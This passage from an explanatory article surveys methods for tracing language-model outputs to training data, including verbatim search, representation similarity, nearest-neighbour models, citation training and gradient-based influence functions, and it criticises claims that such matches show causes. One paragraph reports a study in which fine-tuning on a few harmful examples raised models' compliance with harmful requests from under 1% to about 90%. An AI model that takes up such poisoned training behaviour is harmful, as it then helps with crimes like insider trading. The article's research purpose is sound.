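| Final settings, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 55.1% |

Even with the final settings, nearly half of the first five documents a reader sees were not quite on topic. The true figure might be somewhat worse, because the developers used the same judge to tune the tool and to grade it, and no person scored the final version. The scale also measures only whether a document is about the same thing as the conversation, so a document could score 3 without having affected the answer.

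### What a verbatim match is evidence of

Verbatim matching is useful evidence because long passages rarely match by chance. There are so many ways to put 30 words together that if a model writes a passage of that length that also appears in its training data, it almost certainly learned the wording there or from a copy. The most extreme cases involve whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues studied 200 books in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* and found that some models had memorised a few of them so thoroughly that the researchers could extract the text nearly word for word.

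A match can also help explain a model's error. An Ai2 model with 13 billion parameters gave August 2023 as the end of its knowledge, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Liu reports that OLMoTrace found fine-tuning examples containing the later date, and that Ai2 removed such statements from the training data of its next model. This is probably the best argument for the tool, because the date was wrong and oddly specific, the matching texts were about the same subject, and it is hard to think of another source. But the match only suggested a cause. Confirming it would mean retraining the model without those examples and asking it the same question.

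Most matches are much less informative, because most phrases in an answer also appear in many unrelated texts. *Navigating the Ocean* gives the example "Celine Dion has been involved in philanthropy". A search may find "has been involved in philanthropy" on a page about someone else. Ranking by BM25 is meant to push such pages down the list, but it can do so only if there are better pages to put above them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, describes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025) how he asked an Ai2 model for a conference biography of himself. The biography wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" with a page about Matt Hall, and none of the documents it highlighted was related to Willison.

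In a sense the tool worked correctly, because the model probably did learn how conference biographies sound from pages like the one about Matt Hall. But the tool doesn't show where the two false jobs came from, which is the more natural question.

Arithmetic raises a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues show a model solving a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The whole calculation, including the result of 210, appears in the data from the later stages of training. The model could have memorised it, or it could have learned the general method from thousands of other calculations and applied it. The search would find the same match in either case. One could tell the two apart by asking the model for a similar calculation that does not appear in the training data.

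Verbatim matching also misses texts that say the same thing in other words. The sentence about Seattle's landmark and the Century 21 Exposition states the same fact as the Space Needle answer but shares at most two consecutive words with it, so the tool would never find that sentence, however much the model learned from it.

An experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that near-copies matter a great deal. The researchers trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then collected 50-token passages whose second half a model wrote exactly when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 152,000 such passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest.

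Models retrained without the exact copies still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word, so those copies weren't the only source. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one, which the deletion had missed because of small differences. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and many of the passages still completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

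They also tried to get around exact matching. They took a recent text that the models could not have seen, made up to 2,000 versions of it with some tokens replaced by random ones, and fine-tuned models on these. Even when half of the tokens were replaced, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to write out the original text exactly. Searching the fine-tuning data for any long phrase from that text would have found nothing, even though the model had learned the text only from that data.

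An exact match may be only one of several sources, and a missing match doesn't show that the model made something up. A model can learn a fact from a dozen pages and state it in a sentence that none of them contains. OLMoTrace also shows only the rarest matches, so a sentence without a highlight may still have appeared in the training data.

### Matches read as causes or as citations

Liu and colleagues write that the documents OLMoTrace shows "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output", and that they are not "supporting evidence or citations". Others have described the tool as if it showed both causes and supporting evidence. A press release on Business Wire said users could "verify the sources behind key model outputs", and HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, a guide for university readers, recommends using it to "verify the origins of its outputs".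 Weights & Biases' *Olmo 3 and the Open Model Flow*, a guide for developers, says users can "identify which data samples influenced specific outputs".

A false statement can consist entirely of matching phrases, as with the fair and the tower, and a true statement can have no match. The Decoder's news report *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* therefore goes too far in saying that users can tell whether an answer comes from memorised knowledge, creative combination or pure hallucination.

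Ai2 is partly responsible for the misunderstanding. When it announced Olmo 3, it wrote that with OLMoTrace "you can see not only what the model is doing, but why". That is a claim about causes, which a search for identical wording can't establish.

Readers can use the tool to check facts if they follow Liu's advice to open the matching documents and judge whether the sources are trustworthy. If a reader finds on a museum's website that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 fair, that is a good reason to believe it. But the evidence comes from the museum, and it would be just as good if the reader had found the page with an ordinary search engine. Ten matching pages also may not be ten independent sources, since nine of them may have copied the first.

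### Open models, and models with secret training data

When Liu introduced OLMoTrace in April 2025, it covered the OLMo 2 Instruct models with 32 and 13 billion parameters and a smaller model called OLMoE. Ai2 added it to Olmo 3 in November 2025. Olmo 3.1 followed in December 2025 and is available on the same website. Ai2 has since introduced newer models such as Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, and on 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small models for research on how abilities develop during training. The Olmicro announcement does not mention OLMoTrace. The tool's core code is open, so any company could run it on its own models if it had their complete training data.

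Most commercial models' training data is secret, so outsiders have to search a substitute. Infini-gram covers several large public collections, 5 trillion tokens in total, that developers have used to train open models. Commercial models are probably trained on much of the same material, because most pretraining collections come at least partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with about a petabyte of text. A suffix array for the whole archive would cost about $560,000 a month to store, according to *Navigating the Ocean*. A newer version of the engine, infini-gram mini, shrinks the index to as little as a twenty-seventh of the size of a suffix array and covers 46 terabytes of text, including the archive's data from the first three months of 2025.

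The developers used it to search for questions from standard tests of language models. They found many from two widely used tests, MMLU and SQuAD, on ordinary web pages. This is a good reason to doubt that a high score on these tests reflects ability alone, though it doesn't prove that a particular commercial model trained on the questions.

When a model's training data is secret, how much a match in a public collection reveals about that data depends mainly on the length of the match. A model that reproduces a page of text from the collection almost certainly trained on that text or on close copies, though not necessarily on the collection's copy. A short matching phrase shows only that other people had used it before. In Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty describes such matches as "circumstantial evidence". His group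 had examined a prize-winning short story that readers suspected was written by AI, and found that its phrase "sour tang of fermenting" echoed a line on a fan-fiction website.

Chakrabarty's group has also drawn conclusions from phrases that infini-gram doesn't find. They compared successful self-published books on Amazon in which a detector had identified large amounts of AI-written text with successful ones in which it hadn't. They counted a phrase as rare if it appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's web collection. Rare phrases made up 43.2% of the text in the 100 highest-earning books with large amounts of AI text and 37.6% in the 100 highest-earning books without. Chakrabarty argues that if a phrase is missing from the web collection and occurs in very few books, "one can say with some confidence that it was taken from books".

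The comparison between the two groups is useful, but it doesn't justify that much confidence about any single phrase. The books without detected AI text contained nearly as many rare expressions, and their writers presumably hadn't copied them all. Two romance novelists can come up with the same words for the warmth of a hand through a thin dress, and so might a language model that has learned how such novels sound. A count of zero also applies only to the pages that infini-gram has indexed. The company that trained the model may have used other web pages containing the same phrase, which only the company can check.

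## Finding texts the model represents alike, and models that answer from stored examples

A search for shared words misses the sentence about Seattle's landmark and the Century 21 Exposition. A language model probably represents that sentence and the Space Needle answer similarly because they state the same fact, so a search that compares representations could find the sentence. Caruana's group used much the same procedure in 1999 to find similar pneumonia patients.

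### From a text to a list of numbers

A language model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token at every layer. A 500-token passage therefore has 500 vectors at the final layer alone, and a search needs to reduce them to one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) includes two ways of doing this in its comparison of search methods. One keeps only the last token's vector, which in most language models depends on everything before it. The other averages the vectors of all the tokens. Averaging works badly for long documents. A 20-token footnote about the Space Needle in a 5,000-token report on drains makes up only 0.4% of the average, so it helps to cut documents into short passages first.

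The usual way to compare two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose the vector for the Space Needle answer is (2, 1, 0), the vector for the sentence about Seattle's landmark is (4, 2, 1) and the vector for a sewing guide is (0, 1, 3). (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.) The landmark sentence scores 10 / (2.24 × 4.58) = 0.98, and the sewing guide scores 1 / (2.24 × 3.16) = 0.14.

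The vectors can come from the model that gave the answer. Researchers call this method RepSim, short for representation similarity, and it requires running the model once over every candidate text. The vectors can also come from an embedding model, a separate network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. One index of these vectors can serve any number of chatbots, but like BM25, it gives the same scores regardless of which chatbot wrote the answer.

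Some tools use even less information about the answer. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a feature called Influence Tracing, which, despite its name, only searches the training data of an Ai2 model for documents similar to the user's prompt. Because the search uses only the prompt, it would find the same documents whether the model answered 1962 or 1926.

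### When similar texts had little to do with the answer

Schoenegger and Roth point out that these methods assume a training text influenced an answer if their representations are close together. There is some reason to believe this, because if a model processes two texts similarly, adjusting its parameters to fit one will probably change its output for the other.

The assumption fails for texts with a negative influence, such as a page with the sentence "The Space Needle was built for the 1964 World Fair". Cosine similarity would probably rank this page near the top, even though training on it made "1962" less likely.

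It also ignores how much the model had to learn from a text. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) shows that the standard influence function splits into three parts:

estimated influence = error on the training text × similarity × error on the query

The error is roughly the gap between the model's prediction and the actual next word. The error on the query is the same for every training text, so the ranking depends on the other two parts. Suppose that one text has a similarity of 0.9 but the model already gives its next word a probability of 0.99, for an error of 0.01. Another text has a similarity of only 0.3, and the model gives its next word a probability of 0.40, for an error of 0.60. The products are 0.009 and 0.18, so the less similar text has twenty times the estimated influence. (The similarity in this formula compares how the model's outputs for the two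 texts depend on its parameters, which isn't quite what RepSim compares. The estimate can also undervalue a text that the model learned perfectly.)

RepSim has nevertheless scored well in some tests. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters each on a mixture of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. They then asked the models for things like instructions for insider trading, and searched the fine-tuning data for the examples behind each response. For insider trading, RepSim ranked instructions for stealing someone's identity first. Even when only about 8% of the examples were harmful, RepSim ranked a harmful one first 97.7% of the time for Llama 2 and 96.0% for Mistral.

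The researchers assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones. As a group they clearly were, since Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. But this doesn't show that the identity theft example affected the insider trading answer more than the other 19 did. In another test, Li and colleagues gave the models sentences expressing one of five emotions and counted a training example as correct if it expressed the same emotion. RepSim's first choice was correct about nine times in ten. RepSim is designed to find texts of the same kind, and it did that well here, but this is weak evidence about influence. Schoenegger and Roth also found that rankings by representation and by gradient tended to agree poorly across seven fine-tuned models.

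### A model that looks up stored examples

RepSim searches for similar texts after the model has answered. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a nearest-neighbour language model that uses a search to help choose each word.

They started with an ordinary trained network and ran it once over a collection of texts. At every position they stored two things, the network's vector for the text so far and the word that came next. A collection of 103 million Wikipedia tokens gave 103 million entries. When the model has to predict a word, it computes the vector for the current text, finds the 1,024 nearest entries and gives the closest ones the most weight:

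weight of an entry = exp(−distance) / sum of exp(−distance) over all the entries found

The prediction then mixes these entries with the network's own probability:

p(word) = λ × total weight of the entries followed by that word + (1 − λ) × p(word, according to the network)

The number λ sets how much the stored examples count. A value of 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia.

In an invented example with only three entries, the text so far is "The Space Needle opened in", and the network gives "1962" a probability of 0.60.

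| Stored text | Next word | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors first rode up the Space Needle in | 1962 | 1 | 0.665 |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in | 1889 | 2 | 0.245 |
| Seattle's monorail opened in | 1962 | 3 | 0.090 |

The entries followed by "1962" have a total weight of 0.755, so the probability of that word is:

0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.189 + 0.450 = 0.639

The sentence about visitors contributes 0.25 × 0.665 = 0.166, or 26% of the total. The monorail sentence contributes about 4% and the network the remaining 70%. The Eiffel Tower sentence is the second nearest, but it makes "1889" more likely instead. These shares are exact because the model calculates the probability by adding the contributions.

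An entry's share still differs from its leave-one-out effect. If someone deletes the sentence about visitors, the other two entries take over its weight and the probability falls to 0.517. This drop of 0.122 is smaller than the sentence's share of 0.166. But deleting an entry is quick and requires no retraining, so anyone with access to the stored examples can check both numbers. The shares also help with duplicates. If the sentence about visitors were stored twice, deleting one copy would lower the probability by only 0.02, but each copy would have a share of 0.10.

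The network's 0.450 remains unexplained. If the stored texts are also the network's training data, the sentence about visitors helped set the network's parameters, so it may have contributed to the 0.60 and to the distances in the table. Deleting the stored entry doesn't undo that influence, so a text's exact share measures only its effect through the lookup.

Khandelwal and colleagues give an example about a New Zealand rugby team that toured in the 1880s, "having made a significant impact on the". The next word was "development", to which the network gave a probability of only 0.124. The search found a sentence about the tour's organiser and his "lasting impact on the development", which received a weight of 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.34, almost three quarters of which comes from that one sentence. Few explanations of a language model's output are this clear. For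 a passage about a mushroom that continued "In age, it", for example, the largest weight was 0.031, and other nearby entries were followed by "generally", "has" and "can".

The lookup also improved the model's predictions, lowering its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In another experiment, a network trained on 100 million tokens, with a lookup over 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, while a network trained on all 3 billion without a lookup reached 15.17. A text can therefore shape this kind of model's answer even if the network never trained on it.

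But a better prediction doesn't prove that the model needed those particular texts. *Generalization through Memorization* left open why the lookup helps when the network has already trained on the same data. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), combining two different representations from inside the network gives 55% of the gain without any lookup.

The method also needs a lot of storage at the scale of current models. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each vector to 64 bytes. At that size, the vectors for the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take up about 294 terabytes, roughly nine times the size of OLMoTrace's index. The method also retrieves 1,024 neighbours for each token, so a 100-token answer comes with more than 100,000 stored contexts, and someone would still have to choose a few to show.

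### Teaching a model to name its sources

Another approach is to train a model to name the document it learned something from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a small model of 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 documents of facts about invented people. They gave each document an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", inserted it into the document, and continued pretraining the model on these documents. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents, training it to give both the answer and the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

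When the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could rarely name the source of an individual fact. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those correct answers its first choice of document was right. The surnames might have given the answer away, so the researchers also tried random eight-digit identifiers. The model still chose the right document 39.8% of the time, far above chance with 100,000 documents to choose from.

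Repeating the identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version added fewer tokens by putting the identifier only at the end of each document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving its identifier. This harmed text prediction less but made the answers longer.

The document a model names may have caused its answer or may only be a correct reference for it. In this experiment a correct reference is also the cause, because Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in exactly one document. If the model could answer where Lora Johnston worked, it had almost certainly learned this from that one document. On the web, thousands of pages give the date of the Space Needle, so a model could name one that supports the answer but had no measurable influence on it.

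Citing a source seems to be a separate skill from answering, judging by the model's errors. In more than half of the cases where the model answered correctly, its first choice of source was a document that didn't contain the fact, even though it had learned the fact from another document. The model generates the identifier as text, just as it generates the answer, and does so after completing the answer. The researchers restricted it to identifiers that really existed, which prevents invented sources but means that a wrong citation looks as genuine as a right one.

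### Citing real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from invented biographies to Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and some fictional documents written after the model's original training. They used titles as identifiers. Adding titles to the documents worked badly on its own, so they had other language models write questions and answers that restated the facts in many ways and linked them to the titles. The table gives the percentage of correct citations for a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without special training.

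| Source of the questions | Titles added | Titles and extra questions | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, since the researchers could restrict only their own models to real titles. Even in the best results, about two in three citations were wrong. The method needed 2.75 billion tokens of extra material for an original collection of 390 million tokens. It didn't make the answers worse, though, and accuracy on the fictional documents rose from 24.8% to 31.9%.

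Wikipedia is the easiest case because its titles are easy to guess. Qwen got 20.0% of Wikipedia citations right even without the additional pretraining. A model that mentions the Space Needle can guess that there is an article called "Space Needle" even if it has no record of where it learned the date. Huang and colleagues therefore tested for guessing in a run that used only the fictional documents. On average, 207 other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the right title did. The model got 40.0% of its citations right in the group where the title helped least and 55.9% in the group where it helped most. So the model learned links between facts and documents, but guessing accounted for part of its score.

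For the long answers, a second model judged whether the cited document supported each claim. For the short ones, the citation had to match the document the question came from. Neither test measures whether the cited document influenced the answer. Qwen had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts in its original pretraining, before it saw them with a title attached. The model could also learn a document's facts from the extra questions, even if someone removed the document itself.

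### Models built to trace their own answers

Some developers have changed the model's design so that part of each prediction can be traced exactly. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe one called PRISM. Its last step uses a set of prototypes, which are vectors that training pulls towards clusters of similar contexts in the training data. The largest version has 16,384 prototypes and uses at most 32 of them for each token. Every token's score, before the model converts the scores into probabilities, is a sum:

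score of a token = contributions of the active prototypes + remainder

For "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype favours "bit", as in "a little bit", and another favours words such as "love" and "care". A user can see how much each prototype contributed. The remainder was fairly small in a model trained on children's stories, where removing it raised the loss by 0.64, compared with 8.08 for removing the prototypes.

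A prototype, however, is the centre of a cluster, not a training text. To find the training texts behind it, Ley and colleagues either run a similarity search for nearby contexts or estimate influence from gradients within the prototype part of the model. They tested the influence estimates on five queries by comparing their rankings with those of an established gradient method. The rankings overlapped substantially, and the new method was 470 times faster. But the researchers don't treat the older method as the truth, so this agreement doesn't establish whether removing the texts would change the answer.

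How well PRISM performs compared with an ordinary model depends on the training data. When trained on one web collection, a PRISM model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 48.95% on seven standard tests, and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 48.89%. When trained on another collection, PRISM scored 47.32% and the ordinary model scored 49.67%, and PRISM needed five times as much training text to catch up.

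Two of the PRISM researchers work at Guide Labs, which has built a larger model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced it in February as the first interpretable model that could trace any token it generates to its training data. In March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) went further, promising to trace an output "back to specific training documents that shaped it".

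The technical report that followed in August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), supports a weaker claim. Steerling splits each token's score exactly into contributions from concepts its developers labelled, concepts it found during training, and a remainder, but it finds training documents by a nearest-neighbour search. The system cuts the answer into passages and averages the model's vectors for each one. A small network maps each average into the vector space of a different embedding model, which supplied the vectors for the training data, and the system returns the training passages with the highest cosine similarity. The developers call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account", and explain that estimating the effect of removing a text would take too much computation at this scale.

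A user of Steerling could therefore learn exactly how much a concept raised the score of "1962", and see next to it a web page that the system chose only because it was similar. The user can follow the page's address to check what it says, but can't tell whether the page affected the answer. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports results in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. These results are encouraging, but unlike Ley and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary model, they don't isolate the design's effect on quality. The public software package includes tools for tracing answers to concepts and to words in the prompt, but Guide Labs asks users interested in tracing answers to training data to get in touch.

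## Estimating influence from gradients

A search for similar texts can't establish that any of them affected the answer. An influence function estimates that effect by using the finished model alone to approximate what leave-one-out retraining would show. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much one data point could change a result, often with only a few dozen data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

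### How the formula works

A model is trained to minimize its average loss over n texts, so each text has a weight of 1/n. Removing a tiny amount of weight from one text shifts the best parameters slightly, in proportion to the weight removed. Deleting the text removes its full weight of 1/n, so the formula estimates the resulting shift by assuming it stays proportional up to that point.

The gradient for each text points towards higher loss on that text, so training on it moves the parameters the opposite way. Where the average loss is lowest, the gradients of all the texts sum to zero. Reducing one text's weight moves this lowest point to parameters where the loss on that text is higher and the weighted gradients again sum to zero.

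How far the parameters move depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. If the average loss rises steeply on both sides of the lowest point, a small move restores the balance. If the loss is nearly flat, the parameters have to move a long way. A model with many parameters has a curvature value for every pair of them, and the table of all these values is the Hessian, H. The shift is the gradient of the text "divided" by the curvature, which for a table means multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹:

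change in the parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the text

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. A text can move the parameters further in a direction that barely changes the loss on those examples.

The last step is to see what the shift does to the query. The query's gradient gives the slope of its loss in every direction, so multiplying it by the shift gives the change in loss:

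change in the query's loss ≈ (1/n) × gradient of the query · H⁻¹ × gradient of the text

A positive result means that the loss would rise without the text, so the text made the answer more likely.

### A case small enough to check

A simple example is a model with one parameter, m, trained on three "texts", the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(x − m)². The average loss is lowest at m = 3, the mean of the three numbers. The query is the number 4, with a loss of ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5.

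Without the number 6, the mean is 1.5 and the loss is ½(4 − 1.5)² = 3.125, so the true effect of removing it is a 2.625 rise in the loss.

The formula uses two gradients and a curvature. The gradient of the loss on x is m − x, which is −3 for the number 6 and −1 for the query. The curvature is 1 everywhere, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever m rises by 1.

change in m ≈ (1/3) × (−3) / 1 = −1

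change in the query's loss ≈ (−1) × (−1) = 1

The formula therefore predicts that the mean falls to 2 and the loss rises by 1. The loss does rise, but by more than two and a half times as much. Part of the error comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line, since a mean of 2 would raise the loss by 1.5. The rest arises because the mean falls to 1.5, not 2. Removing the 6 removes a third of the resistance to moving the mean, but the formula assumes that this resistance stays the same.

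For a small change in weight the formula is almost exact. If the 6 counts for 1% less, the mean falls to 2.98997, and the formula gives 2.99. The same calculation for the other two numbers gives:

| Number removed | True new mean | Estimated new mean | True change in loss | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.33 | −0.375 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2.00 | +2.625 | +1.00 |

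The estimates are in the right order, although all their sizes are wrong, and an example-based explanation mostly needs a ranking. For the mean, the error also shrinks quickly with more data, because the true shift is n/(n − 1) times the estimated one. That factor is 1.5 for three numbers and practically 1 for a million.

### What the formula takes for granted

Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. That classifier, like the mean, satisfies the assumptions behind the formula, but language models don't.

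One assumption behind these estimates is that training has converged, so that the gradients from the training texts cancel out. Developers usually stop earlier, because further training costs money and can make a model worse on new text. If training continued, the remaining gradients would move the parameters even if no text were removed.

The formula also assumes that the loss has one lowest point and rises in every direction from it. But a large network usually has many settings that fit its training data equally well. Moving from one to another doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula divides by zero. In other directions the curvature can be negative, which reverses the sign of the estimated shift.

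Researchers usually make two repairs. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version that never has negative curvature for the usual loss, and they add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In flat directions, the estimate depends more on this constant than on the data. For example, with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.001, damping of 0.1 reduces the shift from 1,000 to 9.9.

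Finally, the change has to be small. A change to one text among billions usually is, but a change to a group of texts may not be. Adding up separate estimates for the texts in a group can also miss a joint effect, like that of the two village newsletters.

### An accurate estimate of something else

The repairs change what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Only two are errors in the ordinary sense: the straight-line approximation and the approximate calculation of the inverse. The other three reflect a different experiment:

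- Retraining starts from scratch and may end up at a different low point, whereas the formula describes a move from the present one.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their present values, but nothing holds them there in retraining.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining can also include the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing text.

In their tests, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch. For a small language model, the largest came from stopping early.

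The formula describes an experiment that starts with the finished model. Someone reduces the weight of one text and adjusts the parameters, keeping both the parameters and the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. In the five kinds of image classifier they trained, the formula's estimates had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and 0.81 to 0.99 with the results of this experiment. They conclude that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question than is normally assumed."

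The low correlations with retraining are weaker evidence than they look. For each network, the researchers removed 20 randomly chosen images, one at a time. A random image usually has a tiny effect, which the noise between training runs could easily hide.

Bae and colleagues argue that the formula remains useful because most of its applications do not need exact retraining. For example, someone looking for mislabelled pictures wants a list of suspicious ones to check, which the new experiment can supply. They also argue that it is an advantage to ignore the effect of extra training, which would only obscure the effect of the text.

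This defence of the formula works well when the goal is to clean up data, but less well when the goal is to explain an answer. If an early text taught the model how dates work, a model that never saw it might have developed differently, and a small adjustment to the finished model can't show that. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accept this limit in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They expect their estimates to miss large reorganisations during training, and they leave open how well the substitute experiment captures the training they want to understand.

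### Leaving out the curvature

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take four million terabytes, so every method for large models has to approximate it or do without it.

TracIn does without it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. A step on one text moves the parameters against that text's gradient, so the query's loss changes by a predictable amount:

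fall in the query's loss ≈ step size × gradient of the query · gradient of the text

A text's score is the sum of these falls over all the steps that used the text. If training used one text at a time and we recorded the exact change in the query's loss at every step, the scores of all the texts would add up to the total fall in that loss during training.

In practice, training uses large batches, and nobody knows at the time which answers will later need explaining. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the ideal version's assumptions unrealistic for this reason. The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. It multiplies the product of the two gradients at each checkpoint by the step size and adds up the results.

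The choice of checkpoints affects the estimate. In a test with handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that estimates from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than estimates from the last checkpoint did. By the end of training, the model has learned most of the examples and their gradients are small.

TracIn doesn't estimate the leave-one-out effect, and Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contains duplicates. Both copies of the village newsletter get the same score, and neither loses credit because the other exists. But TracIn also credits a text for a fall in loss even if later training would have produced it anyway or undid it.

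Ignoring the curvature can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.5, and the query's gradient is (1, 1).

| Text | Gradient | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 10 = 0.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

Text A has a larger gradient, but on a parameter that many other texts also constrain. Koh and Liang saw a similar problem in a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they included the curvature, they found that many training pictures of a 7 had made it harder for the model to recognise a 7, though all of them had seemed to help when the curvature was left out.

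### EK-FAC: a cheaper Hessian

Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, kept an approximate version of the curvature, using a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), researchers had applied them to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters.

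EK-FAC starts from the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate matrix for each layer. These matrices are still far too big. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million parameters, so its matrix would have about 4 quadrillion entries.

The method builds an approximation from two smaller tables. One, with 16 million entries, records how the layer's inputs vary together. The other, with 256 million, records how the gradients at the layer's outputs vary together. Combining them would give the right answer for a single token if the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent, but they generally aren't.

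The eigenvalue correction recovers some of the lost accuracy. The two small tables define a set of directions in which the parameters can move, and the program measures the curvature along each direction instead of inferring it from the tables. This adds only 64 million numbers, one for each parameter. The program can then divide by the curvature along each direction, once per query.

The calculation covers only the MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately. These layers contain most of the parameters, but the estimate could miss influence through the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

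Once the curvature is tractable, most of the remaining computation goes into calculating a gradient for every candidate text. Doing this for an entire pretraining collection costs as much as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. One of the two ways they tried to avoid this was to keep only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, using a formula much like BM25. This filter took little computation, but they warn that it misses texts related to the answer by theme rather than wording.

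The other way was to handle many queries together. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, then calculated each training text's gradient once and compared it with every query gradient. This let them search at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens without a word filter, though that was still only a fraction of the training data.

Some of the answers examined came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence estimates were for smaller models that had only been pretrained. The estimates therefore concern how a model becomes able to give such an answer, and don't explain why the finished assistant gave it rather than another.

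### TrackStar: gradients in an index

Chang and colleagues wanted to search all the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, reduces each text's gradient to a list of 65,536 numbers and stores the list, so that a later query needs no new gradients for the training texts. It processes the query's gradient in the same way, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. There are four steps:

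1. The optimizer correction divides each number in the gradient by the typical size of that parameter's gradients, which the training software had already recorded in order to adjust its steps. Otherwise a few parameters with very large gradients would dominate every comparison. This amounts to keeping only the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, the curvature of each parameter on its own.
2. Random projection mixes the billions of remaining numbers into 65,536 sums with random weights. Two gradients that pointed in similar directions before the mixing will usually still do so afterwards.
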